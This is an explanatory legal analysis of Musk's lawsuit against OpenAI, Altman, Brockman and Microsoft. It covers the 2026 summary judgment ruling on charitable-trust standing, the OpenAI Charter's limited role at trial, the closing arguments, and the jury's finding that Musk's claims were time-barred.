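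OpenAI's argument depended on the difference between a trust and an ordinary donation for a charity's general purposes. It argued that commitments about its mission and goals described its general purposes. Every donor gives subject to such commitments, OpenAI argued, so Musk needed restrictions "particular to his own gifts".

This treated the Charter as a description of what donors' money was for, but denied that a donor could sue over it. But the cases OpenAI cited concern the limits that incorporation papers and bylaws place on a charity. When one of the courts wrote "its charter or articles of incorporation", it meant a legal filing. The cases don't show that a statement of principles on a website, such as the Charter, limits how a charity may spend its money.

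OpenAI had other arguments about the gifts. Musk had given the money through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity, which let donors take an immediate tax deduction and recommend grants later, or through YC.org, which received donations for OpenAI while OpenAI waited for tax-exempt status. He had given up legal control of the money before it reached OpenAI, and OpenAI's tax filings listed no restricted donations. OpenAI also said it hadn't asked Musk for contributions after he left the board in February 2018. If so, it can't have used the Charter, published that April, to ask him for money. His later payments, just under $10 million, covered the rent on OpenAI's offices.

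On fraud, OpenAI called the 2017 reassurances "expressions of present feeling" and said Musk hadn't believed them. On unjust enrichment, it said he had never expected anything in return for a charitable gift. It also argued that Musk had brought both claims too late.

### The ruling that sent the case to a jury

At a hearing on 7 January 2026, Gonzalez Rogers said there was "plenty of evidence" of assurances that OpenAI would keep its nonprofit structure, according to Reuters' *Musk lawsuit over OpenAI for-profit conversion can head to trial* (2026). Eight days later, in the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, she let all four remaining claims against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman proceed. At summary judgment, a judge views the evidence in the light most favorable to the side opposing the motion, so she did not decide that Musk was right.

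The judge explained settlor standing much more fully than she had in March. California's Supreme Court had ruled in 1964 that someone with a "special interest" in a charitable trust, and not only the Attorney General, could sue to enforce it. In 2005 a state appeals court let a donor sue over a professorship it had endowed at UCLA. The newest edition of the Restatement of Trusts, an influential summary of the law, explicitly includes settlors among those who can sue, whereas the previous edition excluded them. OpenAI replied that no California court had adopted the change, and that the UCLA donor could sue only because its contract let it recover the gift if the university broke the terms. The judge pointed out that the gift would have gone to another University of California medical school, not back to the donor.

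She was not persuaded by the argument about donor-advised funds either. Musk had recommended the grants and the funds had made them, and she reasoned that ruling against him would make many charitable trusts much harder to enforce.

The judge then described OpenAI's argument that Musk had given for its general purposes, "consistent with OpenAI's charter and mission". This is her only use of the word "charter" in the order. She wrote it in lower case and cited no exhibit, so it isn't certain that she meant the 2018 document. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) attaches the quoted phrase to Musk's conditions, as if the judge had found that the Charter supported them, but in the published order the phrase is part of OpenAI's argument.

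Musk said he donated on two conditions, that OpenAI be open source and that it remain a nonprofit. Neither is in the Charter. The judge found a genuine dispute about whether he had set these conditions and left it for trial. But she disagreed that a donor's condition has to add something to the charity's existing mission. A gift to a research hospital "to support medical research" can create a trust even though medical research is what the hospital already does. By that reasoning, a gift made for a purpose stated in the Charter could also create a trust.

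Brockman's private notes, written five months before the Charter, were the most damaging evidence against OpenAI. In November 2017, after he and Altman had reassured Musk, Brockman wrote that they "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit". If they became a for-profit within three months, he added, "then it was a lie". He also thought it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him". The judge found that a jury could infer from the notes that Brockman meant to deceive Musk.

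The judge also relied on an early 2018 email from Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, as evidence of what Microsoft knew. In March, the month before OpenAI published the Charter, Altman had told Microsoft about plans for a commercial venture, and Scott wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew. The email was one reason the judge let the claim that Microsoft had aided a breach of duty proceed, though she ended the other two claims against the company.

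The jury would also have to decide whether Musk had sued in time. He filed the federal suit in August 2024, so the fraud claim was too late if he had discovered, or should have discovered, the alleged fraud before August 2021. OpenAI pointed to a draft term sheet for the for-profit arm that Altman sent Musk in August 2018, and to a draft announcement in March 2019. Musk answered that these disclosures were "bare bones". There was no evidence that Altman had told him the details of the profit cap, which was more than $250 billion, or that OpenAI had moved "substantially all" of its assets out of the nonprofit. By 2019 the term sheet put the Charter's principles ahead of profit, but the judge considered the draft only as evidence of when Musk knew about the for-profit.

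## What part did the Charter play at trial, and what did the verdict decide?

The OpenAI Charter was in evidence at the trial in April and May 2026, and one of Musk's lawyers questioned Greg Brockman about its line on a fiduciary duty to humanity. It doesn't seem to have played a larger part. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so nobody ruled on what the Charter or any other document had promised him.

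### What was left to try

Three claims reached the jury. Musk accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI's nonprofit of breaching a charitable trust. He accused the same three, plus OpenAI's for-profit company, of unjust enrichment, and he accused Microsoft of aiding the breach. The two fraud claims that had survived summary judgment in January were no longer in the case, so it now depended on what terms came with Musk's gifts. Piedmont Exedra's *The jury leaves us hanging* explained that Gonzalez Rogers had separated these claims from a much larger suit for an early trial, leaving the remaining claims and counterclaims for later.

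In *Pretrial Order No. 1* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the judge provided for nine jurors and told the parties that the jury would decide whether Musk had sued in time. Neither that order nor the next one calls the jury advisory, but it was advisory by the time it deliberated. According to Local News Matters' *In the hands of humans*, the judge could reject the jury's verdict, though she had said she would probably follow it, and she alone would decide any remedies.

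Her second order, *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), excluded an October 2025 memorandum in which OpenAI promised California's Attorney General that its new company would publish the Charter. The judge reasoned that nobody from the Attorney General's office would be at trial to answer questions, and that the memorandum disclaimed any effect on other cases. Witnesses could say that OpenAI had negotiated with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, but not how the negotiations ended. Musk had asked her to exclude this evidence, even though the memorandum gave the Charter some official standing. He presumably did so because it would have hurt him more to have witnesses say that neither attorney general had objected to the restructuring.

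She also limited evidence on AI safety. She allowed Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of Musk's experts, to testify that AI carried substantial risks and that companies had strong incentives to pursue AGI anyway, but not that the results could be catastrophic. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) reports that during the trial she repeatedly stopped both sides from arguing at length about safety. She said there might one day be a trial about AI damaging humanity, but "that is not this trial". Musk's lawyers therefore had little opportunity to use the Charter's commitments on long-term safety.

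### Exhibit 24

The Charter was Exhibit 24. Lawyers had to publish each exhibit once the judge admitted it, and The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) lists the Charter among the documents released on 1 May. The Charter is not among the exhibits The Verge marked with an asterisk as the most important.

Brockman took the stand three days later. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, Musk's lawyer brought up OpenAI's founding and "its charter", quoted the line "our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", and asked whether Brockman might have breached that duty. "I don't believe that happened," Brockman said, adding that OpenAI had created the best-resourced nonprofit in history. The line comes from the 2018 Charter, not from the founding. The question was a reasonable attack on Brockman's character, since jurors heard the same day that his stake in OpenAI could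 be worth more than $30 billion. But it did little for the trust claim, because a duty to humanity doesn't show what terms Musk attached to his money.

KTVU's account does not mention "merge and assist", the pledge to stop competing with a safer project and help it. It may still have come up, since no reporter's notes cover eleven days of testimony in full. But it had no obvious relevance to the case, because Musk was not accusing OpenAI of refusing to help a rival. The closest testimony came from Josh Achiam, now OpenAI's chief futurist, who was a young safety researcher there when Musk left in February 2018. Achiam recalled challenging Musk in front of the staff because he seemed to want to race toward AGI, and said Musk called him a "jackass". Less than two months after Musk left, OpenAI published the Charter, in which it expressed concern about a race in the late stages of AGI development.

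### The "corporate charter" Musk relied on

On 30 April, Musk conceded that no contract governed his donations. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI* (2026) reports that he said he gave because of OpenAI's founding mission and after a review of its corporate charter. "If you make a nonprofit, it's a nonprofit," he told the court. The corporate charter he mentioned must have been the certificate of incorporation, since the OpenAI Charter came after most of his gifts and never mentions nonprofit status.

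The jurors may not have seen the version of OpenAI's incorporation papers that Musk read. The Verge describes Exhibit 16 as the papers filed on 8 December 2015, but the passages it quotes seem to come from the amended certificate of April 2020, which dropped "open source". If so, unless the original was also in evidence, jurors saw a much weaker commitment to openness than the one Musk says he relied on.

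Musk's lawyer then asked him about Altman's September 2017 email, in which Altman said he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Musk testified that he kept funding OpenAI because of such commitments, and called them "the whole basis" of his $38 million. The dates don't support that, because about $31 million of the money had arrived before Altman wrote the email. Jared Birchall, who ran Musk's family office, put the gifts at $15.4 million for 2016 and $16 million for 2017 in emails from August 2017.

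### Witnesses on what bound OpenAI

Brockman testified that he had never promised Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, and had never heard him attach a condition to a contribution. Sam Teller, Musk's former chief of staff, said in a video deposition that he hadn't heard of any conditions either. Teller's testimony was probably more damaging to Musk, because Brockman had an obvious interest in denying the conditions and Teller had less of one.

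Jurors also heard from Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who fired Altman in 2023. They testified about the firing, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), and Steven Molo, Musk's lead trial lawyer, used their testimony to argue that Altman was dishonest. Altman's honesty affected whether jurors should believe his denials. The judge remarked that the trial "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe", Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported. But Musk's gifts could still have been unconditional even if Altman was dishonest.

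The nonprofit experts mostly testified about how nonprofits usually operate. David Schizer, for Musk, said that people at nonprofits usually accept lower pay because they understand that the mission is the goal. Daniel Hemel of New York University, for OpenAI, said that for-profit affiliates are "pretty much the norm" for large nonprofits. John Coates of Harvard, also for OpenAI, said it had turned $60 million into $200 billion. Schizer's testimony could help show that OpenAI had strayed from how charities normally behave, and Hemel's could help show that it hadn't. In the reported testimony, none of the three addressed whether a statement of principles like the Charter can bind a charity.

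### The closing arguments

Molo and OpenAI lawyer Sarah Eddy made their closing arguments on 14 May. Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026) summarized Molo as saying that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves while failing to open-source their technology or prioritize safety, "as required by OpenAI's founding charter".

Molo, or Bloomberg in paraphrasing him, combined openness from one document with safety from another, and no single document quite matches that description. The 2015 certificate's statement of purpose covers open source but not safety. The 2018 Charter covers safety but warns of less publishing, and the amended certificate says only that OpenAI "may" support efforts to develop the technology safely.

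Molo had a better argument about degree. He accepted that OpenAI could have a for-profit subsidiary, but compared what had happened to a museum gift shop taking over the museum and selling the Picassos, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Musk had similarly testified that OpenAI couldn't move "a supermajority of the nonprofit's value" to a for-profit. That limit is appealing, but Musk needed to show that it was in the terms of his gifts. The certificate's ban on private benefit comes closest to it, and the Charter has nothing similar.

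Eddy told jurors that no document corroborated Musk's story and that he had placed no restrictions on his donations. She was largely right about the paperwork. Records of his monthly payments from 2017 to 2020 label them "general support". Musk also knew that the terms of a gift mattered. In August 2016, when Altman was negotiating a donation of computing power from Microsoft, Musk wrote to him, "Gifts are only as good as the T&C."

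She went too far in saying there was no evidence that OpenAI's leaders had made any commitment to keep it a nonprofit. In September 2017, Musk refused to fund OpenAI until he had a firm commitment, and Shivon Zilis told him that Brockman and Sutskever knew they would have to guarantee they would stay. A jury could have found that this exchange placed a condition on Musk's donations, but only on those he made afterward.

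The jury instructions probably helped Eddy. Gonzalez Rogers told jurors that a gift for a charity's general purposes does not create a trust. Her example of a specific purpose was a gift to a hospital for medical research "on a particular disease". Her hospital example in January had not specified a disease. The narrower example gave jurors more reason to treat a gift made for OpenAI's overall mission as an ordinary donation.

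### Why Musk was too late

Local News Matters set out the time limits, which came from the jury instructions.

| Claim | Time limit | Date Musk sued | Cut-off for earlier knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | 3 years | 5 August 2024 | 5 August 2021 |
| Unjust enrichment | 2 years | 5 August 2024 | 5 August 2022 |
| Aiding the breach (Microsoft) | 3 years | 14 November 2024 | 14 November 2021 |

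A claim was too late if Musk knew or should have known before its cut-off date that he could bring it. The article *Elon Musk said Sam Altman ‘stole’ a non-profit* (2026) reports that jurors had to consider whether Musk should have known before August 2021 that OpenAI was spending resources outside its mission or launching a for-profit affiliate.

Musk answered that he had not yet had anything to sue over. He testified that Microsoft's 2019 and 2021 investments had not breached the trust, and said that fearing your car will be stolen is different from having it stolen. In his view, the breach came with Microsoft's much larger deal in 2023, which Molo called a "horse of a different color".

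OpenAI argued that the limitations period had begun by 2019, when it created the for-profit arm, and many documents supported this. The term sheet that Altman sent Musk in August 2018 was in evidence twice, as Exhibits 236 and 827. In an email that was also in evidence, Birchall called the term sheet a "pretty plain vanilla for-profit structure" and doubted that it fitted the story of a "noble cause for humanity". Altman's messages to Musk about the capped-profit arm in March 2019 were also exhibits. Eddy told jurors that OpenAI had publicly amended its certificate to remove the open-source language. KTVU gives the year as 2022, which would be after the cut-off for the trust claim, but the amendment OpenAI described in its court filings dates from April 2020.

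Microsoft's lawyer, Russell Cohen, kept returning to a post from September 2020 in which Musk wrote that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". More than three years later, Musk made almost the same accusation in his first complaint.

The Charter would have been poor evidence of early notice because it doesn't mention a for-profit, and the trial coverage doesn't record anyone using it that way. The term sheet, however, was a problem for Musk. He could hardly cite its warning to investors, which was already in the August 2018 version, without reminding jurors that he had received a description of the for-profit three years before the cut-off.

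The jurors began deliberating at 8:30 a.m. on 18 May. The courtroom deputy handed Gonzalez Rogers a note at 10:23 saying they had finished, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). She was already hearing evidence on remedies from an expert who attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's contributions.

The jurors answered only two of the eight questions on the verdict form, according to Chakraborty's *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits*. On Question 1, all nine found that the trust claim came too late. Following the form's instructions, they then went to Question 3, found that the unjust enrichment claim also came too late, and skipped the remaining questions.

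Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict as the court's own and dismissed the claims from the bench. She said she was ready to dismiss on the spot because there was "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding".

Musk's claim that Microsoft aided the breach of trust failed because it depended on his claim against OpenAI for the breach itself, which he could no longer pursue. Under the verdict form's instructions, jurors skipped the questions about Microsoft, so they never applied the November 2021 cut-off. Daily Journal incorrectly reported that the jury had cleared Microsoft on limitations grounds too.

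### What the verdict left open

Because the jury found that Musk had sued too late, it did not decide whether his gifts created a charitable trust, what its terms would have been, or whether OpenAI breached them. It also did not reach the defenses of laches (the argument that Musk's delay had unfairly harmed the defendants) or "unclean hands", which OpenAI based on his efforts to hire away its staff for a rival business.

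Both sides claimed more than the jury had found. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said there was no question that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity. William Savitt, who led OpenAI's defense, said the jury had found Musk's stories to be "stories, not facts". Savitt also called the decision substantive, which is easier to defend, because time limits protect people who make plans and spend money believing their actions are allowed. Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI by 2023, and unwinding that would have been very expensive.

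Musk said the same day that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Other claims and counterclaims were still pending, so Molo planned to ask Gonzalez Rogers for permission to appeal without waiting for them. She had promised the parties a brief written ruling on the dismissal. According to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026), she also suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the question of when the time limit ran out was factual. Appeals courts rarely overturn factual findings that have evidence behind them. If Musk succeeded, he would most likely win only another chance to prove there was a trust.
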